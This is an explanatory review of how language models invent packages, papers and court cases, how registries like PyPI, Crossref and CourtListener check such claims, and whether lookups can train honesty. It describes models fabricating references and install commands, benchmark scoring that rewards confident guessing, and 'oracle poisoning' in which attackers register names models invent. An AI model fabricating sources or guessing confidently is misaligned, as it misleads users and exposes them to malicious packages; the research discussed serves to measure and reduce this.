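# Invented packages, citations and court cases: AI claims that something exists, and whether checking them can train honesty

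## Existence claims and how they are checked

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, sometimes refer to things that do not exist. Their answers may include court decisions that no court issued, papers that nobody wrote, and instructions to install software that nobody has published. Researchers usually call these errors "hallucinations", a loose term for fluent output that is false or unsupported. Most false statements are hard to check mechanically, but these are often easier because someone keeps a list, for unrelated reasons, where the thing would appear if it were real.

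The best-known case is a passenger's lawsuit against the airline Avianca. In 2023 the passenger's lawyers filed a brief that relied on *Varghese v. China South Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. ChatGPT had generated it. Opposing counsel questioned the decision, and the judge reported the results of the checks in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (Castel, 2023). The appeals court's clerk found no case with a party named Varghese since 2010, when the court's electronic filing system began. The docket number on the decision belonged to a different case. The decision was not in Westlaw or Lexis, the two big commercial legal databases. Its citation gave page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, but that page falls inside an opinion from a different court. At least four of the cases cited in the fake decision also appeared not to exist.

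A clerk can check whether *Varghese* exists by searching for it, which takes no legal judgement. Lawyers can argue about the point the case was meant to support, that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit on a passenger's claim.

### What counts as an existence claim

An existence claim is an explicit or implied claim that a named thing exists. Implied claims matter more, because models rarely state that a thing exists and instead cite it, import it or quote from it.

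Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 models impossible programming requests, some of which named software packages that had never existed. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model they tried, answered a request for one such package with an install command, a usage example, a set of options and a security tip. Every line presupposes that the package exists without having to assert it. Another model, MiniMax-M3, credited a non-existent package to Microsoft, which takes away the reader's reason to check.

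Some models warned that the package might not exist but wrote the code anyway. Dasu and colleagues count that as a hallucination, which seems right because the install command works the same way with or without a warning above it.

An *invention* is an existence claim about something that does not exist; the research papers mostly call it a hallucination or a fabrication. A *registry* is a list used to check names, and a *lookup* is a check against that list. A *verifier* is a program that does lookups and returns a verdict (some papers call it an oracle). A *false alarm* is a verifier's report that a real thing does not exist.

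### Three ways for a reference to be wrong

The simplest error is citing something that does not exist, as with *Varghese*. A reference can also point to a real source but get a detail wrong. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) collects errors from court filings, including one in which a lawyer cited a Pennsylvania decision under a Westlaw number that belongs to another case. A third error, *misattribution*, is citing a real source for something it does not say, even if the reference's details are correct. One motion in the collection cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real decision, for a rule about what a plaintiff must show to prove defamation, but the decision contains no such rule.

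Code can contain the same three errors, as well as ordinary bugs. Dasu and colleagues separate bugs from hallucinations by asking whether a perfect debugger could repair the program without changing what it depends on. A sorting routine that stops one item too early is a bug, while an import of a module that does not exist is a hallucination, because debugging cannot create the module. A made-up version number for a real package is a wrong detail, and a false claim about how a real function behaves is the equivalent of misattribution.

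A lookup finds invented sources. It can also find wrong details if someone compares the reference with the record. It cannot find misattribution, because that requires reading the source. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) presents a program for checking references in scientific reports that deliberately leaves out misattribution and tests only whether the paper exists and whether its details are right.

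The first two errors can be hard to tell apart, so whether a reference counts as invented depends partly on where someone sets the cut-off. A reference with a real title but the wrong authors and year could be classed as a real paper badly cited or as a paper that does not exist. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) treats the two as distinct failures. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reserves "total fabrication" for references that share nothing with any real work, and has a separate category for those that mix real and false parts. *CiteAudit* (2026) counts errors in two or more fields as the most severe form of fabrication, even where the reference is presumably based on a real paper. The checker that Khajavi and colleagues built scores each reference from 0 to 10 on how well it matches the nearest real paper, and uses two cut-offs, tuned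 on sample data, to separate "exact", "minor" and "major".

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education papers, counted a reference as invented only if repeated searches by hand failed to find it and some of its details were demonstrably false. A study with a less cautious criterion could report a quite different number of invented references from the same bibliography without either study being mistaken.

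### Where to look each thing up

A package is a bundle of code for other programmers to reuse, and a package manager is the tool that fetches it. Python's usual manager is pip. When a programmer types "pip install" and a name, pip downloads the files from a public registry called PyPI, the Python Package Index. JavaScript's equivalent is npm. PyPI's *Index API* has one request that returns every registered project and another that takes a single name and returns that project's files, versions and status. The second request ignores capitalization and treats hyphens, underscores and dots as the same character.

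Python programs load a package with an "import" line, and the name on that line may differ from the package's name in the registry. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* gives the standard example, an image library that programmers install as Pillow and import as PIL. PyPI does not enforce any link between the two names, and several packages can share an import name. A verifier that searches PyPI for the names in import lines will therefore reject some real imports and accept some invented ones.

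Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, avoided this problem by not relying on import lines. They took package names from the install commands in the models' answers, asked the models which packages a piece of code needed, and asked which packages would help with the original question. They then compared all the names with the registry's master list.

**Functions.** A package's API (application programming interface) is the set of functions it offers to other programs. There is no general registry of functions, so a function's existence has to be checked against a particular version of the package, since functions can be added or removed between releases. In practice, this means compiling or running the code and seeing whether it produces an error. Dasu and colleagues sort hallucinations by the earliest stage that would catch them. Some code does not parse.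 Some parses but fails when it tries to install, import or call something that doesn't exist. Some runs without error but has a false claim in a comment or in the explanation around the code, which a compiler does not check.

**Papers.** Most journal articles carry a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that leads to the article's page even if the publisher moves it. Publishers register most of these codes with Crossref, an organisation whose records anyone can search. Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex are broader indexes, and arXiv hosts preprints, which are papers that authors post before or instead of publishing them in a journal. Khajavi and colleagues search all four because each has gaps that the others partly fill.

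A search by title usually returns the nearest candidates rather than a clear yes or no, and the verifier must decide whether the best one is close enough to count as a match. A search by identifier can also mislead. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* uses the term "identifier hijacking" for citations whose DOI or link works but leads to a real paper with a different title and different authors. A reader who clicks and sees a paper may well not check whether it matches the citation.

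**Court cases.** American lawyers cite a decision by volume, reporter (the series of books that prints it) and page. CourtListener, a free database run by the non-profit Free Law Project, accepts such citations and returns a numeric code. According to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, 200 means that the database has a match, and 300 means that it has several. A citation to volume 33 of a reporter called "Umbrella" returns 400 because no such reporter exists. A 404 means that the citation has a proper form but CourtListener could not find it, so the case may still exist. The reviewer in LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) tried a checker built on this service. It gave the same "not found" message for real cases with only a Westlaw number as for cases the reviewer had made up.

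A checker can test a web address by visiting it. The server normally returns a 404 error if the page doesn't exist, whether it never existed or was removed last year. An archive of old web pages can sometimes show which is the case, though no archive is complete. An address that works may still lead to something other than what the model described.

**People.** Nobody keeps a list of everyone. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, point out that a large database of facts can omit a scientist without any sign that someone is missing. It is also unclear whether a list of scientists should include everyone with a doctorate or only people employed as scientists.

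A claim that a person exists can be much easier to check when it is limited to a particular role, such as being a party to a lawsuit. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that in October 2026 a federal appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi trial judge whose orders had cited fabricated parties and a non-existent case. Although no registry could show that a person of a given name does not exist anywhere, the court's own file shows who the parties to the lawsuit are.

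### When a missing entry proves absence

Long before language models, database researchers worked out when a missing entry shows that something does not exist. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, uses the example of an airline's database. If it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, we conclude that the flight does not go there. Reiter called this the closed-world assumption: whatever the database does not contain or imply is false. The assumption is legitimate only where, in Reiter's words, "There are no gaps in our knowledge." Under the opposite, open-world assumption, a missing entry means "unknown".

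Razniewski and colleagues put the difference into a formula. Let $K$ be the list one has, $K^i$ the ideal list with nothing missing, and $\sigma$ a selection from it, such as "physics papers from 2020". Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|\sigma(K)|}{|\sigma(K^i)|}$$

is the share of the real entries that the list contains. The list is complete for that selection when recall equals 1, and only then does a missing entry prove absence.

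Even a small gap in a registry's coverage can make many of its "not found" results false alarms. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model produces 1,000 references, of which 50 are invented, and that the registry lists 90% of real papers. The lookup fails for all 50 inventions and for 95 of the 950 real papers, so about two thirds of the "not found" results are false alarms. If the model improves and invents only 5, that share rises to about 95%, which makes the same registry less useful for flagging inventions.

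PyPI comes close to the airline database because pip gets its files there. If PyPI has nothing to download under a name, "pip install" with that name fails, and there is no more authoritative source to check. However, pip's *Finding and choosing files (index and PackageFinder)* gives PyPI as only the default source. Users can add others, so a company's private package may be real but absent from PyPI. PyPI's list is also complete only for what pip can fetch from it, and a name can be taken without having any files. A developer explained on a Python mailing list that one project page returned 404 because its owner had removed the files while keeping the name (David (2015), in *Why are some packages on pypi.python.org/simple, but have no page?*).

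Crossref is far from complete for papers in general. Of the 982 real physics references that Khajavi and colleagues gathered, 835 led to arXiv, which registers its DOIs with a different agency. Crossref often has the journal version of such a paper, if one exists. Another 40 of the references were items such as theses, technical reports and databases.

Between these extremes, some registries are complete for only part of what they cover. According to Liu and colleagues, CanLII, the free database of Canadian judgments, has generally complete coverage of cases decided after 2001. They quote a Canadian tribunal that expected litigants to do "a simple search on CanLII". American litigants have no free equivalent. CourtListener returned nothing for 129 correct citations in the test set that Liu and colleagues used.

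Even an incomplete registry can expose an error when a citation gives a specific location, such as a docket number or page, and something else is there. The lawyer in *Mata* defended the citations by stating that one of the missing decisions was unpublished and that the copies showed only what an online database made available. That might explain a gap in Westlaw, but not why *Varghese* carried another case's docket number or why its cited page fell in the middle of another opinion. Such a mismatch shows that the citation is wrong, though by itself it cannot distinguish an invented case from a real one with a mistyped page number.

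A successful lookup proves existence only if everything in the registry is genuine, but on PyPI anyone can register an unused name, including one that a model has invented.

### From a verdict to a training score

Models acquire most of their knowledge by learning to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which is a word or piece of one) in an enormous amount of text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. It makes the same kind of correction for a word in a DOI as for a word in a poem, and it never checks the DOI against a registry.

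In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A verifier can supply the score, so lookups can be used to train models as well as to check briefs. But the closed-world assumption then becomes part of the training. If the verifier treats every missing name as an invention, the model loses points for citing a real but obscure thesis. It can avoid the penalty by citing only famous papers or by abstaining, which means naming nothing.

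## Four views on what to do about invented names

Developers could use a registry to train models, leave invented names for whoever runs the code to deal with, change how tests score guesses of every kind, or have ordinary software check each name against a registry before it reaches the user. Each proposal has serious advocates, who disagree partly about facts and partly about which errors are most worth reducing.

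### Train the model against the registry

The case for training starts with how clearly a registry shows whether a package exists. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, call package existence deterministic, because a name either appears in PyPI's index or doesn't. A program can therefore label a model's mistakes without anyone reading them. Their method uses those labels to make invented package names less likely and real ones more likely.

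They think the same approach would work for bibliographic databases, API specifications and formal systems such as Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. They exclude open-ended factual claims because nobody has a reliable automatic check for those, so the proposal is fairly modest and covers only errors that a machine can recognise.

A package name is also convenient to correct because it takes up a few tokens in a predictable place, such as an install command. Training can act on those tokens and leave the surrounding code mostly alone. A wrong explanation of how a function behaves may involve a whole clause rather than any single word. Spracklen and colleagues treat such errors as out of scope.

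They also care whether the fix is in the model or in a filter on its output. A filter has to check every answer, which requires access to the registry and adds a delay, and the model keeps inventing names at the same rate. If the filter rejects an answer and requests another, the new answer may contain a new invention. Training changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so the improvement remains even where nobody has installed a filter. This would help someone who copies an install command from a chat window, for example.

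Another option is to wait for better models. Spracklen and colleagues doubt that this will work, because models have kept inventing packages as they have grown, and because they think ordinary reinforcement learning mostly changes which answers a model prefers and leaves its underlying knowledge as it was. The second reason may also count against their own method, which likewise works by making some names more likely and others less so. But for package names, changing those likelihoods could well be enough.

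Goyal (2026), in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a Stanford course project, makes a similar argument about references. Developers commonly improve a model's answers by asking people to rate them and training the model towards the answers they prefer. Goyal argues that this method works poorly for references. A fake reference can have a plausible title, authors who look right for the subject and a well-formed DOI, so annotators have to search a database to catch it, and they won't do that reliably when they have many references to check. A second model trained to imitate their ratings may then reward references that merely look right, whereas the result of a database lookup doesn't depend on how convincing a reference looks.

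Goyal also hypothesizes that the training should work because a reward for real references could bring out knowledge models already have. Models have read many real references and presumably retain some of them, but learning to predict the next word does not specifically reward producing references that match the databases. The new reward could not bring out a reference the model never learned, and in that case the best outcome would be for the model to cite nothing.

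A fake reference is a problem even when the claim it supports is true, because a reader who wants to follow up the claim won't find the source. Goyal's example is medical advice, where a fake reference can also lend authority to a false claim.

Goyal calls the signal from a lookup "unspoofable", which is fair as a point about style but too strong for a registry that anyone can add to. Spracklen and colleagues warn of *oracle poisoning*, in which an attacker registers a name that models tend to invent. The verifier then counts the name as real, and training reinforces it instead of suppressing it. They recommend training on a saved copy of the registry that someone has audited for such entries. They also acknowledge that their verifier checks only whether a package exists, not whether the code uses it correctly.

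### Worry about the errors that pass the check

That last limitation is important to a different view, which holds that inventions are the easy errors and that effort should go elsewhere. Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, responds to developers who lost confidence in coding models after one invented a method (a function attached to a particular kind of object) or a whole library. Willison thinks they gave up too soon. When they run the code, an invented method produces an error, which they can fix themselves or paste back into the model. When he wrote the post in March 2025, some coding systems already ran their own code, read the error and tried again automatically.

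Code therefore comes with what Willison calls "a powerful form of fact checking for free". In ordinary prose, he says, catching a false statement takes a critical eye, good intuitions and practice at checking facts.

Willison worries more about code that runs but does the wrong thing, like the sorting routine that stops one item too early. Such code produces no error message and usually looks excellent, with sensible variable names, convincing comments and a logical structure. A reviewer may relax when reading it, just as a reader relaxes when given a fluent, confident answer. Willison thinks somebody has to use the program and watch what happens, because neither careful review nor even a comprehensive set of automated tests can prove that it does what its author wanted.

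On this view, a developer who spends a day making a model invent fewer methods is working on errors that running the code would have revealed anyway. Willison also thinks that users can easily avoid many inventions by trying another model, giving the model example code for an unfamiliar library, or choosing libraries that have been around long enough for models to know them well.

All this assumes that someone runs the code and that an invented name makes it fail. The post mentions both invented methods and invented libraries, but both assumptions are safer for methods. An outsider can't add a method to somebody else's library, so a call to an invented one will normally fail. But if an attacker has registered an invented package name, the install command works and runs the attacker's code.

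Krycho (2025), in *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*, replied the following week. Krycho accepts Willison's ranking for the sake of argument but draws the opposite lesson about trust. Whether a method exists is about the most basic fact in programming, and a tool can often check it without running the program. Krycho argues that a model that gets this wrong will get subtler things wrong too, so developers are right to lose confidence when they see an invented method. Krycho also dislikes the word "hallucination", because it suggests that a model works differently when it is wrong than when it is right.

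Willison and Krycho agree on more than the titles of their pieces imply. Both expect subtle errors in generated code, and both think it is useful to distrust that code until there is some reason to trust it. But Willison regards an invented name as a small obstacle, while Krycho regards it as a "smell", programmers' slang for a surface sign of a deeper problem.

If Krycho is right, training against a registry could remove the invented methods but leave the subtle errors, so developers would lose a visible warning of errors that were still there. If the same training made the model more careful in general, they would no longer need the warning. To know which would happen, we would need evidence on how closely the two kinds of error go together, and neither post offers any.

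For citations, the corresponding question is whether anyone read the source and whether it supports the claim. The motion that misused *Blackwell v. Eskin* would pass any existence check. Goyal concedes that the project rewards citations for existing, not for being relevant, and that in the worst case a model could attach real citations to false statements. Goyal leaves this harder problem to the big AI companies, expecting their wider work on aligning models with human values to deal with it.

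A real but irrelevant citation is arguably worse than an invented one. A reader who looks for an invented paper finds nothing and becomes suspicious, but one who finds a real paper will probably trust the claim more, unless they read the paper with some care. Training a model to cite only real papers could make this misplaced trust more common.

But the analogy with code is only partial. Programmers run their code anyway, so they get the check Willison calls "free". Looking up a citation is an extra chore, and the lawyers in *Mata* filed their brief without successfully doing it. Willison uses prose as his example of where errors are dangerous. One can consistently think that invented methods matter little and invented court cases matter a lot.

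### Stop rewarding guesses

Invented names could also be one symptom of a much more general problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that three popular chatbots, asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong answer. It also reports that a model asked for Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

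Kalai and colleagues treat a wrong dissertation title and a wrong birthday as the same kind of error, a plausible guess where the model should have answered "I don't know". Unlike the birthday, the title names a document that doesn't exist, and a library catalogue could expose it, but their theory covers plausible falsehoods in general. One part is a theorem about why models would produce some of these even after learning from error-free text. The rest addresses why later training fails to remove them.

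The second part is about exams. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above 0. Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that admits uncertainty and one that always guesses. The one that always guesses scores higher. Developers choose models and training methods partly by these scores, so over time they select for guessing, whether or not they intend to.

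Coding benchmarks have the same structure. SWE-bench, one of those Kalai and colleagues examine, gives a model real software to repair and then runs tests on the result. A repair that depends on a non-existent package will normally fail and score zero. Admitting that it can't solve the problem also earns the model zero, so a model loses nothing by trying a package name that might exist.

This is why they don't put much faith in special tests for hallucination, and presumably wouldn't in one for invented packages. They compare hallucination with the habit of beginning too many answers with "Certainly". One extra test could fix that habit, because a model can drop the word without losing points on any other test. But most of the well-known tests reward guessing, so a developer who trained a model to abstain more often would see its scores on them fall.

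Their remedy is to change the scoring of the main benchmarks. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than, say, 90% confident. In general, for a confidence threshold $t$, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. At a threshold of 90% a mistake costs nine points, and a model that is only 80% sure does better to abstain. At a threshold of zero a mistake costs nothing, and the test is an ordinary exam again.

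Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that negative marking is an old idea. They add that the question should state the penalty, which they call an "open rubric". If the penalty is hidden, the right amount of guessing depends on a number the model hasn't been given, so a cautious model will do well on some tests and badly on others. If the penalty is stated, one model can do well on all of them by guessing when the penalty is small and holding back when it is large. We would want roughly the same from a coding assistant, which might reasonably offer a doubtful package name during a brainstorm but shouldn't put one in an install command.

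On this view, a model can stop inventing things without being able to answer every question. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the first paper, gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no Māori can simply answer "I don't know", while a model with a little Māori has the harder task of estimating whether its answer is right. Recognising that it can't answer a question can take a model less ability than answering correctly, so waiting for bigger models may be the wrong strategy.

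Kalai and colleagues admit that real users hardly ever state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to be careful when the instructions mention a penalty and keep guessing when they don't. The proposal also needs a way to mark the answers, such as a set of birthday questions with known answers. Package names could be checked by looking them up in the registry.

### Let other software check the names

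If a list settles whether a name is real, the simplest policy might be to check the list. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) take this view of packages in *PackMonitor*. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who collected errors from court filings.) PyPI's names form a finite list, so a program can decide whether any given name is on it. They argue that this makes invented package names preventable in a way that most false statements aren't. Their program blocks unlisted names while the model is writing an install command.

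They object to the alternatives mainly because none guarantees that the model will stop inventing names. Showing the model relevant registry entries, asking it to check its own answer and retraining it can all reduce inventions. A big reduction would be enough for most purposes, but not for security, because an attacker needs only one invented name that the model keeps repeating.

Liu and colleagues also object that retraining needs a carefully prepared set of examples without any inventions, which is expensive to build and goes out of date as people publish new packages and withdraw old ones. They add that retraining can damage the model's general ability to write code. A list is much easier to maintain. Its owner can refresh it from the registry, and a company can add its private packages, which removes one common source of false alarms.

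Some support for this comes from researchers who favour a different remedy. Kalai and colleagues find invented references puzzling, because a publication tends to appear in many places and their theory mainly predicts errors about facts that appear once. They suggest that the fault may lie in how models represent such things, and note that a neural network is less reliable than a database of publication titles. In their 2025 paper, they also describe a system that would never hallucinate because it uses only a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. They meant it as a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable, and nobody would want it as an assistant. But it does suggest a sensible division of labour, in which the model writes the text and a database is used to verify the names.

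The guarantee depends on the list, because the program blocks real packages that are missing from it and lets through any attacker's package that it contains. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that they tested install commands in chat answers, while a project can name its packages elsewhere, such as in a separate requirements file. A listed package may also be incompatible with the rest of the project.

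Blocking can also make an error harder to notice. When the program stops a model from writing an invented name, the model has to finish with a name on the list. That may be the package the user needed, or an unrelated one that starts with the same letters. The invented name would have failed at installation, but the unrelated package installs normally, which is a worse error by Willison's ranking. A program that only flagged the unlisted name would avoid this, though it would leave the user without an answer.

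The objections from the other camps apply to some kinds of outside check but not others. Spracklen and colleagues are right that a model can invent another name when it tries again, but that problem affects programs that reject finished answers, and this one intervenes earlier. Their point that a check protects only the places where someone has installed it applies to both kinds of program. Goyal objects to retrieval, in which a system searches for sources before it answers, because it needs an up-to-date index, uses more time and computing power, and can pick up false material from the web. A program that only looks up finished references in Crossref avoids the problem of false web material, and Goyal's own verifier makes the same kind of lookup during training.

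Kalai and colleagues caution more generally that search reduces errors but sometimes finds nothing useful, and that a model developers have selected for guessing will then guess. This problem matters less for package names, where a program can refuse any name not on the list, than for references, where a failed search may mean only that the index is incomplete.

### Where the views conflict

These views are largely compatible. Spracklen and colleagues state that their training doesn't replace checks on a model in use, and a developer could easily do both. Someone who agrees with Willison that inventions are easy to catch has good reason to let software catch them and save human attention for other errors. The conflict is over the stronger claim that outside checks make training unnecessary. That claim is plausible for a company that controls every tool its programmers use, but much less plausible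 for a model that anyone can download.

Lookups and better scoring also need each other. A lookup can establish whether a reference is real, but someone still has to decide how much an invented one should cost compared with citing nothing. The reward in Goyal's project shows how much depends on that choice. An answer with no references scores −1, which is there to stop the model from escaping penalties by never citing anything. Otherwise the main part of the score is the share of references that are real minus twice the share that are not. If each reference has probability $p$ of being real, the average is

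$$p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2,$$

and this beats −1 whenever $p$ is above one third. So, leaving aside a small deduction for sentences without a citation, a model with nothing better to offer than references that are probably fake still scores higher by citing them than by citing nothing. The verifier could be perfect and the reward would still favour guessing of the kind that Kalai and colleagues complain about.

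The remaining disagreements are about facts. Training and blocking both assume that the lookup is nearly always right, which is more doubtful for papers and court cases than for packages. A faulty lookup used for blocking may reject one real thesis, but the same fault during training may teach the model to avoid mentioning theses altogether.

The reason models invent names matters too, though perhaps less than it seems. If a model invents a package for the same reason that it invents a birthday, scoring that discourages guesses should reduce both. If models are just bad at storing names, better scoring may produce more abstentions but no more correct names, and a database would help more. Either way, invented names could remain the better target for training, because a registry makes them easy to check.

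Training against a lookup also has to work on new prompts and new names, without making the model worse at its main job. If the gains are small or the side effects large, the case for not changing the weights gets stronger. Even a large gain wouldn't show whether the model has become more careful about claims that no registry covers or has only learned which names are safe to mention. Krycho suspects that obvious and subtle errors go together, which would be a reason to track both during training.

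Willison's view of whether inventions deserve the effort depends on how many of them running the code normally would reveal, and whether it would reveal them before they do any damage. Spracklen and colleagues think the damage can come first, because an attacker can register a name in advance if a model invents it predictably. Invented packages are among the more dangerous errors in code if attackers often do this, but if they rarely do, most are a nuisance that ends with an error message.

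## How often models invent things, and how often the check is wrong

Published rates of invention run from under 0.1% to about 95%, largely because they measure different things. The highest come from asking a model for a list of references and counting the ones that don't exist. The lowest come from the reference lists of published papers, where most entries probably never came from a model. Researchers also divide by different totals, some by the number of references and others by the number of papers. A paper with one invented reference among fifty counts as one affected paper, but only 2% of its references are invented, so a conference can have inventions in 3% of its papers but only about 0.1% of its references.

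### Packages

The usual baseline is *Package Hallucinations*, in which Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 on 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models, whose weights anyone can download. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. About half the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, and a language model wrote the rest. The prompts were split evenly between Python and JavaScript. Each model answered each prompt once, which gave 199,840 answers.

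A script collected package names from the install commands and import lines in those answers. In November 2026 Churilov looked up the doubtful ones in the live registries, using two kinds of request for each registry, and repeated both at least 12 hours later. A name counted as absent only if all four lookups failed to find it. Churilov also checked whether each existing package predated the answer, because a package registered afterwards was still an invention when the model named it.

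| Model | Share of package mentions that were invented | Share of answers with an invention | Share of answers that were refusals or had no usable code | Share of mentions in earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 4.62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 5.41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 5.80% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 5.89% |
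| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 6.10% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per mention but the lowest per answer. Churilov ran it on its lowest reasoning setting to save money, and nearly a third of its answers were refusals or had no usable code. These answers can't name a fake package, so they lower the rate per answer but don't affect the rate per mention. The rate per mention is the relevant one for someone looking at a particular install command.

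The last column shows how much the count depends on the check. Earlier versions of the paper compared names with saved package lists from 2025 and treated an import name that wasn't on the list as an invented package. They counted 1,394 invented mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5, of which only 1,098 still counted as invented under the new check. Of the other 296, 189 were the import names of real packages, like PIL for Pillow, 51 referred to packages that already existed when the model named them, 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name, 11 remained uncertain, and one was a variant spelling of a real package.

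Roughly a fifth of the apparent inventions were checking errors, and the other four models' rates fell by similar amounts. Some errors of this kind probably remain, because Churilov recognised import names with a table of about 1,157 common ones, and a rarer name would still count as an invention.

The saved lists also caused errors because they were out of date. Of the 2,464 different names that reached the live check, 161 belonged to packages that already existed when the model named them. Anyone who trains a model against a saved copy of the registry, as Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues recommend for security reasons, would have the same problem. The copy excludes new packages from attackers, but it also excludes legitimate new packages, and the model loses points for naming those.

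The best models' rate of invention has barely changed since 2024, going from 3.59% of mentions to 3.63%. The much larger apparent improvement in open models comes from comparing the average for 2024's open models with DeepSeek V3.2, one of the strongest open models available when Churilov ran the test. Churilov warns that smaller open models still in use may be as bad as the old ones. Since Churilov rechecked only the new names, some of the apparent progress may also come from the better check. When checked against the saved lists, the five models scored between 4.62% and 6.10%, about the same as 2024's commercial models.

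The rate of invention depends as much on the prompts as on the choice of model. About 5% of package mentions were invented packages when a language model had written the question, compared with 2% to 3% when the question came from Stack Overflow. For all five models, the rate per mention was at least 2.3 percentage points higher for Python than for JavaScript, although in 2024 JavaScript had the higher rate. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make the new rates misleadingly low.

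### References that models write on request

Models do much worse with references. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 areas of computer science. It searched for the titles of the 331,809 usable references in bibliographic databases and then on the web, and found that half were invented. DeepSeek's model had the lowest rate of invented references, at 14%, followed by GLM-4.5 at 21% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 22%. The rate was 51% for GPT-5 and 95% for Tencent's small Hunyuan model.

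The check seems to have been good enough for this purpose. The researchers went through 400 references it had rejected and found that 392 were invented. They found no mistakes among 400 it had accepted.

These rates are high partly because of the task. The models had to give a fixed number of references for each prompt, so a model that could correctly cite only six good papers on hardware architecture still had to list ten. Xu and colleagues therefore call the results a controlled baseline, not an estimate of how often models invent references in ordinary use. The variation by field and year is more informative. Even for DeepSeek's model, the rate was 2.6% in computer vision and 52.5% in a catch-all category for other computer science. Across all the models, 28% of the references dated 2000 were invented, compared with 99% of those dated 2025, a year for which the models had little or no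 training data. A student who asks for the latest work is much more likely to get an invented reference than one who asks about a famous older paper.

### References in published papers

Invented references are much rarer in published papers than in models' suggestions, as one would expect, since authors can throw out the bad ones before submitting. But the first attempts to measure this included some serious mistakes.

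In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to any source. A reader then asked how that figure fitted with İlter's own breakdown of errors. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) withdrew the figure and checked the same papers again, taking the references from their uploaded source files instead of the text of the PDFs. Of the 9,012 scholarly references that could be checked, 13 (0.14%) were fabricated.

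The first audit failed because extracting text from a PDF often loses the spaces between words. A DOI would run into whatever came next, and the program would look up the whole string and find nothing. The program flagged 939 citations, none of which was a fabrication. The new audit automatically confirmed 652 of them as real works. Another 208 matched nothing in the papers' reference lists and were probably scraps of tables and captions. The program also extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers, and those 16 contained nine of the 13 fabrications.

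Even the improved program was poor at finding fabricated references. It flagged 49 references as likely fabrications, but only five were fabricated. It missed eight others, filing them as partial matches because their titles were close to real ones. İlter found those eight by going through 326 doubtful references with the help of an AI assistant. Nine of the 13 fabrications were what İlter calls "chimeric", meaning they combined pieces of real papers under the wrong authors, title or venue. Two of those nine carried the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted.

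Larger audits also find low rates per reference. Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on machine learning and computer security. They could not trace 603 of the references, or about 0.03%, and these appeared in 0.86% of the papers. The share of papers with either an untraceable reference or one that gets a real paper's details badly wrong rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025.

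*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* gives a similar figure for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It uses data from GPTZero, a company that makes tools for detecting AI-written text. GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted in 2025, had people check the program's flags, and found 100 invented references in 53 papers, or 1.1% of those scanned. About two thirds of the invented references had nothing in common with any real work, and most of the rest mixed real and false details.

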